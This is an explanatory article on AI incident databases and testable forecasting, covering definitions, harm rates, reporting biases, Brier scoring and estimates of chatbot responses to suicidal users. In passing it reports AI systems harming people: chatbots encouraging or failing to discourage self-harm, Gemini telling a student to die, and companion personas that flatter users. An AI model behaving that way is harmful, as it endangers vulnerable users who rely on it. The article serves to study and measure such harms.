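# Incident databases and falsifiable forecasting as tools for assessing AI risk

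## What an incident record and a testable forecast are

AI risk assessment is the attempt to judge which harms AI may cause, how likely they are and how bad they would be. Much of the debate concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so it is easy to hold a view that no event could count against. Two tools help with this. An incident database collects events in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. A falsifiable forecast is a prediction that states in advance what observation, by what date, would count against it. Similar methods existed before AI risk assessment. Aviation investigators have long kept shared records of crashes and near misses, and by 1950 meteorologists had a way to score forecasts that gave a probability of rain.

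### Incidents, near misses and exposure

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors usually decide by asking whether someone claims that the event meets the definition. The definition also requires an event. When researchers showed that slight changes to a street sign can fool a machine-learning system, that was not an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. A general warning about deepfakes in online dating is not an incident either, because it describes no specific case.

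"Near harm" is what safety engineers call a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that advises its 38 member states on policy. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss, is a "hazard". A driverless car that narrowly misses a cyclist is therefore a hazard under the OECD definition, but an incident under the definition that includes near harm. In aviation, a cockpit fire that the crew quickly put out is an "incident", and the same fire is an "accident" if it burns them, as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*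 (McGregor, 2020) explains.

Even with a settled definition of an incident, it is not obvious what counts as a single incident. In McGregor's database, 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes share one incident number. If one chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to a thousand people, is that one incident or a thousand? *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the field's unresolved questions.

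Assessing risk also requires comparing the number of incidents with how much a system is used. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", which might be measured in miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot holds 10 million conversations in its first year and 100 of them end in harm. In the second year it holds 40 million, and 200 end in harm. The number of harms has doubled, but the harm rate has fallen from 10 per million conversations to 5. A hospital planning for patients needs the count, while an engineer who wants to know whether the chatbot has become safer needs the rate.

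That example assumed that every harm reached the record. Now suppose that journalists reported all the harms in the first year but only half of them in the second. The 200 recorded cases then represent 400 real ones, the rate is 10 per million in both years, and the product is no safer. If they instead reported a quarter of the harms in the first year and all of them in the second, the rate fell from 40 per million to 5. The record shows 100 cases and then 200 in all three scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note more generally that a raw count combines how readily people report, how widely they use the system, and how often a use does harm.

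*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, for 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing safety work. That may be right, but the counts cannot establish it, or the reverse, without a measure of how much the systems were used. Companies rarely publish how many people use a given system or for what, so for most kinds of AI harm this denominator is a rough estimate or missing. In aviation, where the denominator is known, McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, which a count of crashes alone could not show.

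News-based records also overrepresent some harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its method favours acute and legally visible events, while a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event. An empty category is even weaker evidence about a harm, which may have occurred without being recorded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which borrows its scheme from disease surveillance, therefore calls its first phase "No Evidenced Occurrence" rather than "no occurrence".

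### What makes a forecast testable

The claim "AI will soon cause a serious disaster" has a more precise version on Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in 2021 dollars. When 136 forecasters had answered it, their collective estimate was 80%.

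The first version is hard to prove wrong because "soon" and "serious" are undefined. If 2032 passes without incident, a defender can say that "soon" meant later, and if a trading program loses somebody $50 million, a defender can say that the loss wasn't serious. The second has a defined event, a date and a probability. It also has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened, and these narrow the forecast more than the headline suggests. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of such questions, the AI system must have behaved unexpectedly. A disaster that a person ordered an AI to cause doesn't count, and neither does one that came from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. So the 80% is a forecast about malfunction, and someone who mainly fears that terrorists will misuse AI could consistently give a much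 lower number.

A testable forecast gives its probability as a number because words of probability mean different things to different people. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes an exercise in which workshop participants translated "fair chance" into percentages ranging from 15% to 75%. An adviser who writes "fair chance" can also claim to have been right whatever happens.

A question passes the clairvoyance test, a common check on wording that comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, if someone who could see the future could say without further discussion whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* includes "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among its examples of questions that do poorly on this test. Someone who could watch every AI system in the world still couldn't answer it, because nobody has defined how to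 tell one AI goal from another. The guidelines recommend replacing such a question with several narrower, testable ones that together cover most, though usually not all, of what the asker wanted to know.

The best criteria specify the source that will settle the question. A good example is a question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026), dated July 1, 2026, on whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. It will be resolved using the national statistics office's August 13 release. But a precise rule can still miss what people care about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved "no" because the rules required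 confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

### Why one outcome settles little

A probability forecast is falsifiable in the sense that evidence can accumulate against it, although a single outcome can strictly refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it does not happen. This does not refute the forecast, because events with a true chance of 80% fail to happen one time in five. But if a rival had given the event a 20% chance, then the rival gave the actual outcome a probability of 80%, while the first forecaster gave it 20%. An onlooker who began undecided between the two should now favour the rival by four to one.

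To pile up the evidence one needs a score. The usual one takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ if the event happens and $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

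Squaring has a useful consequence, which is that bluffing does not pay. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance is 80%. An honest answer has an expected score of $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$. Rounding up to 100% in order to sound bold changes that to $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.20$, which is worse, and retreating to a cautious 60% also gives 0.20. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted it because weather forecasters had been tailoring their forecasts to the grading system. A forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them, Brier wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself". (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2, double the modern ones.)

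A second measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. Brier published an early test on 85 rain forecasts. When the forecast chance was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they were far too confident.

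Calibration alone does not make a forecaster skilled, though. *Calibeating* (2022) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and no even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores differ accordingly, at 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

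Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes more questions than most people expect. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 percentage points off competing with one who knows the true chances, on questions that are close to coin tosses. Over 100 questions, the worse forecaster has about a 16% chance of finishing ahead. Over 400, the chance drops to about 2%. MacKay once won a football prediction tournament of 64 matches by a margin of 0.002, and he says he was probably lucky. Few people who make predictions about AI have a record of close to 400 resolved questions.

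Forecasters must also answer the same questions if their scores are to be compared. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Brier scores are not comparable across events of different frequency. If events happen 5% of the time, a person with no insight who forecasts 5% each time averages 0.0475, a better score than an excellent forecaster of close elections would get.

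Forecasts of rare catastrophes are hard to test by observation. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year and another gives 10%, a year without a catastrophe favours the first by only 99 to 90. Ten such years in a row favour the first by about 2.6 to 1, which is still weak evidence for choosing between such different forecasts. Forecasters who disagree about such an event therefore have to look for nearer and more frequent events on which they also disagree.

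### The most likely year and the middle of the distribution

Many forecasts about AI concern when something will happen. A forecaster who thinks about this carefully will spread probability over many years, and then has to summarise the spread. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone:

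| Year | Chance it happens in that year | Chance it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 12% | 57% |
| 2031 | 10% | 67% |
| 2032 or later, or never | 33% | |

The modal year is 2028, but the median date falls in 2030, the year in which the running total first passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because a third of the probability is spread thinly over 2032 and beyond. This forecaster gives a 70% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of 2028, so the headline "expert predicts 2028" would mislead nearly all readers, even though it is accurate about the mode.

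A third number, the yearly probability, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For 2028 it is 20 out of the remaining 90, or 22%. For 2030 it is 12 out of the remaining 55, also 22%. Later years get a smaller share only because the event may already have happened, not because the forecaster thinks the milestone gets harder to reach after 2028.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had mixed up these summaries by comparing its old modal year with a new median. In the table above, that comparison would show a two-year "delay" for a forecaster who had not changed any numbers.

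### The case for each tool

The argument for keeping records is that designers fail to imagine what will go wrong. Hardly anyone planning a translation feature would have listed the risk that it might turn "good morning" into "attack them" and get the user arrested, but McGregor's database includes that case, and the next team can search for it before launch. People can learn from such records which harms occur and how. The argument for dated predictions is that a person's model of the future can otherwise go uncorrected for decades. Someone who believes that AI progress will soon stall, or soon run out of control, can explain almost any past event in those terms. If they put 80% on a defined event by a fixed date, the outcome can count against their belief.

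Incident databases and forecasts cannot replace each other. A database would contain no AI-caused catastrophe today whether such a catastrophe were impossible or three years away. If a harm would be too large to learn from afterwards, some kind of forecast is needed before the first entry appears. But an engineer cannot use a forecast of 80% by 2032 to decide what to repair, because it contains no information about which system will fail or how. Forecasts also depend on records, since somebody has to document the deaths or damage before the Metaculus question can resolve "yes".

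## The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor

Before 2020, anyone researching AI failures had to read through lists that a few individuals kept on Google Docs and GitHub. McGregor found these lists incomplete and hard to search, and started the AI Incident Database to replace them. It opened in late 2020 with more than 1,000 reports. The project began inside the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies, which share seats on its board with non-profit groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit set up for the purpose, now runs it.

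According to the AI Incident Database's account of its history, contributors gathered early entries by taking key words from links they already had, searching Google for them and reading the relevant results on the first three pages. They left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm. From the start, therefore, the collection favoured failures that somebody had written about and that Google ranked highly.

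### The argument from aviation

McGregor argues for the database by comparing AI with aviation, where shared records of failures have helped improve safety. Builders of AI systems had no such records, so one company could repeat another's mistake without knowing about it. In one early entry, a system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. An engineer who finds this case can add pictures of people on vehicles to a self-driving car's safety tests.

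Aviation has much more than a shared record, though, and McGregor credits record-keeping with only part of its improvement. Expert investigators examine the flight logs and write up both the technical and the human causes of a crash, while the AI Incident Database depends mostly on what journalists could find out. Airlines must report accidents, and they know how many flights they operate. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the United States combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting of AI incidents and have an agency investigate them.

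Some evidence also suggests that publicity alone does not stop a failure from recurring. The database's entries for mid-2026 include a lawyer whom a US court sanctioned over false citations from ChatGPT, in a case dated January 2025, and an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed in April 2026. By then lawyers had had ample opportunity to learn about the problem. The record may still be useful, because no database counts the lawyers who read about such cases and then check their citations. But nobody has a figure for AI comparable to deaths per passenger mile, so the claim that the database prevents harm is plausible but unproven.

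McGregor's second model, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system used in computer security, supports a more modest claim. The system numbers every publicly disclosed software weakness, 141,076 of them by 2020, so that companies, researchers and security tools can all refer to the same one. The AI Incident Database likewise gives AI failures shared reference numbers, and this comparison doesn't depend on investigators or flight counts.

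### From news report to numbered entry

Incident 1374 concerns an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In February 2026 the alert, purportedly generated by an AI system, reportedly led staff towards giving intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient, for whom extra fluid can be dangerous. A clinician intervened in time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the case among the 109 entries added between February and April.

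An entry of this kind begins when someone submits a link to a public report through a form on the website. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, and some also run keyword alerts and searches. They counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. The AI Incident Database's leaderboard credits 3,336 reports to the lead editor, Daniel Atherton.

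An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. Under the AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide*, there must be a specific event, the harm must be more than "ordinary friction", and the AI system must pass a but-for test: the harm would not have happened without it. The sepsis case qualifies because the database accepts near misses. The but-for test often requires judgement because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. Perhaps a nurse with a paper checklist would have raised the same alarm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) treats this uncertainty as unavoidable and notes that similar uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. The guide also calls for cautious titles, and the title of incident 1374 contains "purportedly", "reportedly"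 and "potentially".

The editor also has to check whether the event is already in the database. A later article, lawsuit or correction belongs with the original entry, and an editor who misses the connection will count one event twice. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that compares each new report with existing incidents and suggests likely matches. Even a careful editor can't always tell what should count as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. The database has a single entry for all the families, though each could reasonably have had its own.

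The last step is to classify the incidents. The Partnership on AI's members disagreed too much to settle on one scheme, so McGregor designed the database to let outside groups add their own, called taxonomies. CSET's taxonomy separates tangible harms, such as an injury, from intangible ones that observers usually can't see directly. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records what the system was for and why it failed, and marks each technical cause as known or potential. Classification is slow. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held more than 750 incidents, and annotators had classified 214 under CSET's taxonomy and 188 under Goals, Methods, and Failures.

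Researchers at MIT have since used a language model to sort the database's incidents by type of risk, cause and harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* presents the results, which makes it possible to compare years. The tracker's makers had not yet fully validated an expanded version when Booth (2026) described it in January in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*.

### Issues and variants

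Many submissions describe an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. McGregor and colleagues created a second category, the "issue", for these. One example is a news report that China had developed an AI "prosecutor" able to press charges with "97% accuracy". The editors expected such a system to harm someone eventually. Paeth and colleagues plan to align issues with what the OECD calls hazards.

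A "variant" is an incident that has the same causes as a known incident, produces similar harm and involves the same AI system. The database can list variants under the original entry instead of numbering each one separately. Otherwise, if a popular translation program made the same sexist assumption for a million users, the million resulting entries would make other incidents hard to find. A large set of variants can also serve as a safety test for the next system, because it contains inputs that have already caused harm.

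Entries can therefore represent very different amounts of harm. Incident 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned over harmless images. Incidents 1567 and 1568 cover two delivery robots, from different companies, that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. Counting entries gives the two crashes twice the weight of all the Discord bans.

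### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects incidents automatically. A commercial news platform supplies clusters of articles about AI-related events, and a language model labels each event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The model also writes a summary and the reasons for the label. This method finds far more events than human editors can. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. By early December the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined.

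Some of that difference comes from the method. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first reports may become a second entry for the same event. Coverage of a serious incident often continues for months, through analysis, lawsuits and anniversaries. The filter also lets through articles that combine several cases to describe a trend.

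The entries for a single day, December 2, 2026, show that the total is not a count of dangerous events. They include Microsoft's report of an AI-assisted break-in at an internet provider, which is a clear incident, but also Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, reached the year before. Elon Musk's warning in interviews that AI could cause human extinction is listed as a hazard, with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm.

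According to the same page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The comparison is with news coverage, not AI use, so more stories about data centres and share prices would lower the figure even if AI systems did just as much harm as before.

A third record, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, grew out of one of the early individual lists, kept by Charlie Pownall. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes it as similar in method to the AI Incident Database. Both draw mainly on news and trade media, accept submissions from the public and have editors review them. AIAAIC covers controversies as well as incidents.

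*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three sources in September 2026. It removed OECD events in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone. The monitor had listed 9,218 incidents that spring, so at least about a third of its entries must have been removed or merged with another record. It still contributed more than twice as many incidents as the two human-edited collections combined (2,872).

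### A cluster from Kosovo

Between May and July 2026 the AI Incident Database added 148 entries, numbered 1471 to 1618. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for those months sorts them into ten groups. Scams and impersonation come first with 27 entries, followed by political influence operations with 25.

Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Several describe fake videos of politicians, and others concern depictions of airports full of emigrants supposedly flying home to vote. The number is high because Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's fiercely fought election, turned to the local press and then looked for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. Fourteen of the 15 are in the political group, which would otherwise have had 11 entries and tied for sixth place instead of ranking second.

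Atherton therefore warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harms occurred in a country, at a company or during the period. The cluster depended on where Atherton looked as well as on what happened in Kosovo, and an editor who had spent those weeks on the Slovenian or Kenyan press might have produced a different one. The search was still worth making because it preserved cases that an English-language reader would never have found.

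The dates are misleading in a similar way. The 148 new entries are 36% more than the 109 from the previous three months, but fewer than 60 of the new ones carry an incident date between May and July, and some go back to 2020. Such delays are normal in these records. Where Allmendinger and colleagues could find both the date a harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of the incidents it was at least 485 days. A chart of recent months will therefore usually leave out events that editors have not yet found.

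### How harms drop out before they reach a database

Mengesha and colleagues set out six filters that a harm must pass before it becomes an entry. The fifth is that a contributor must read the news about it, and the Kosovo cases nearly went unrecorded because no contributor had read the local news.

1. Detection: someone has to notice the harm. An applicant whom a credit-scoring model marks down for living in the wrong postcode may see only a refusal.
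2. Attribution: someone has to recognise that AI was involved. People who lose money to a fake video seldom learn which program made it, and Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer.
3. Recording: evidence has to exist and survive. A company may log too little of what its system did, or somebody may destroy the logs.
4. Disclosure: a person who has the evidence must report it. Companies have little incentive to do so, and governments may suppress cases connected with terrorism.
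5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. Cases that appear only in local or non-English media often drop out here.
6. Scope: the report has to fit the definition. A recommendation algorithm that slowly makes politics more hostile may never produce an event that an editor can date.

Modest differences in the chance of passing each filter compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fatal robotaxi crash has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and a biased credit decision has a 50% chance. Then 26% of the crashes would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the credit decisions. If the two harms were equally common, the database would hold about 17 crashes for every credit decision.

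Atherton told Booth that the growth in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the totals are still useful as a lower bound, because so much goes unreported that even a database with some duplicates probably undercounts most kinds of harm.

### What researchers have learned from the records

Despite these gaps, researchers can use the records to answer some questions well, especially those that don't depend on how common a harm is. Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. US securities law requires listed companies to describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The team collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to sort both the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100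 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Suitable filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In 950 of these (50%), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 only afterwards. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of news.

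Two incidents involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, illustrate the contrast. In November 2024, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already listed "harmful content" among the risks of AI in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, but Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in any filing.

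To test whether the gap was an accident of which risks companies happen to list, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year 1,000 times. On average, the shuffled data showed prior disclosure for 29% of social system harms, compared with 1% in the real data. Missing incidents are unlikely to overturn this result, because at most 2% of the companies ever had such a risk in their current filings, so unrecorded incidents would have had almost no disclosures to match.

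The 50% figure is less reliable because it depends on a generous rule for counting disclosures. Under that rule, Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about a chatbot that produced false information. A stricter rule would count fewer disclosures. The study also covers only companies that file with the US regulator, so it leaves out OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

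Researchers can also use the records to find out where protection fails. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* does this for its 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two researchers read each case and recorded the harm and the failure that most directly caused it. They traced 779 incidents, or 59%, to the way people had deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse and only 196 to technical faults in the AI.

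At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls never used the app, so an age check or a content filter on their own accounts could not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, a detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The error was an ordinary one, but nobody confirmed the alarm before the police acted.

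These examples show that testing a model in isolation will miss some serious harms. The percentages are less reliable. Before the two researchers settled their differences, their agreement on the type of failure scored 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. The counts also reflect the sample's bias towards acute, visible events. Sexualised depiction was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases, while the category for children becoming desensitised had none.

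The third use is to track how reporting shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes are gaining share of the coverage, some are losing it, and others attract attention intermittently. These trends can alert a regulator to a subject that the press has started or stopped noticing.

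Shares are easy to misread, however, because they must add up to 100%. Suppose that 30 of 100 reports concern privacy in one year and 40 of 200 do so in the next. Privacy's share has fallen from 30% to 20%, but there are ten more privacy reports. The same may have happened with malfunctions. In the MIT tracker, the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. Over much of the same period, Booth reports, incidents in which people used AI maliciously grew eightfold, and since 2023 deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. So many deepfakes could lower the share of incidents due to malfunctions even while the number of malfunctions rose.

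## From counts to rates: chatbots and self-harm, and robotaxi crashes

Between 2024 and 2026, news stories described the suicides of people, often teenagers, who had confided in AI chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Some families sued, alleging that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. We can't determine from these cases whether talking to a chatbot about suicide has become more or less dangerous, because newspapers don't report the conversations that went well. Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate this from the limited data that companies have published. Robotaxis make a useful comparison, because US law requires companies to report their crashes and one company also publishes how many miles its robotaxis drive.

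### A question with a denominator

The method begins with a four-part question, which Mengesha and colleagues call SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. In their main case, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the timeframe is a calendar year. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them, whether or not the user comes to harm. A question about deaths would need different data and could have a different answer.

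The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. Read the number from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Confidence in the result is only as high as the weaker of the two estimates allows. The last step is to compare the trends, which gives one of four trajectories:

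| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

### Rebuilding the chatbot estimate

No public source counts conversations about self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues built a second-tier estimate. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% of these users were in the United States. Over the same period, ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to about 60%. Scaling up the US figures to include the other platforms gives about 34 million weekly US chatbot users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.

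OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to all US chatbot users gives about 51,000 such conversations a week in January 2024 and 365,000 a week in December 2025. The totals are about 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave responses that it considered undesired. Based on those results, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 60% of responses were undesired through July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update. They multiplied the number of conversations each month by that month's percentage and added up the monthly figures.

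| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and harm per exposure fell, so the trajectory is mitigating, even though there were 1.6 million more undesired responses in 2025.

The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor to test how much errors could change the result. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of being between half the estimate and twice the estimate. Using factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, a program draws thousands of random combinations of the two values and records the trajectory of each. In the published results, 58.6% of the combinations are mitigating, 31.6% are unclassifiable and 9.8% are escalating.

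Those weights include a deliberate penalty for disagreement among the draws. Before the penalty, the same inputs give about 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% too flat to classify. The program subtracts the share of draws in which harm per exposure rose from the share in which it fell, which leaves about 0.68. For exposure, which rose in practically every draw, the difference between the shares is about 1. The program multiplies these two scores to get 0.68, divides that weight among the four trajectories, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore a cautious score, lower than the model's probability that responses improved. The decimal places mean little, because the uncertainty factors are also rough judgements.

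### Testing the assumptions

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's test results. If the 0.15% figure is too high, both totals are too high, but the share hardly changes. The fall in the share from 60% to 33% is based only on those tests. The estimate keeps the share at 60% for 19 months, including early 2024, for which OpenAI published no test results. All of the improvement comes from the last five months of 2025.

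The yearly totals also hide a sharp fall in the second half of 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 undesired responses a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025 and 29,000 a week in December 2025. The December number was close to that of January 2024, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

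OpenAI ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, in which models probably respond badly more often than in ordinary ones. If the rate of bad responses in ordinary conversations were a tenth as high in both years, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million, but the proportional fall would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the models improved much more on the test conversations than on real ones. So the estimate is better evidence of the direction of change than of the number of people who received a bad response.

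It also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. If 40% of the 2025 conversations took place on other platforms, and those platforms did not improve at all, the overall share would be 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 60%, or about 44%, still well below 60%. But the problem could be getting worse for one group even as the average falls. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, and its personas tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or such platforms separately.

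Incident databases add little here. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, but nearly all of these came from two entries about general problems, one of which was OpenAI's own statement. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about trends.

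### Harms that nobody could classify

Mengesha and colleagues worked through four further cases and could not classify three of them.

- AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms: in the security data they used, breaches at firms known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most records did not give the firm's size, so the fall may be noise. Nobody counts the attacks that failed, so exposure is unknown as well.
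- Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error: public records contain only a handful of cases a year. Seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police, who do most of this work, have no common count. The latest survey of how many cities use the technology dates from 2020.
- Investment scams that use deepfakes: complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only the 2025 report says how many mentioned AI (about 4,400), and nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it.

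In two of these cases, the missing exposure figure is the number of attempts by criminals, who have no reason to report them. More news stories about successful attacks would not supply that number.

### A single index for frontier AI

A more ambitious approach combines many kinds of incident into one rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides an index of incidents by an index of use for the most advanced AI systems. The incident index combines AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose almost fourfold and the usage index rose about 19-fold, so the rate fell by about 80%. The lead author works for a company specialising in AI insurance,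 where such a rate would help to set prices.

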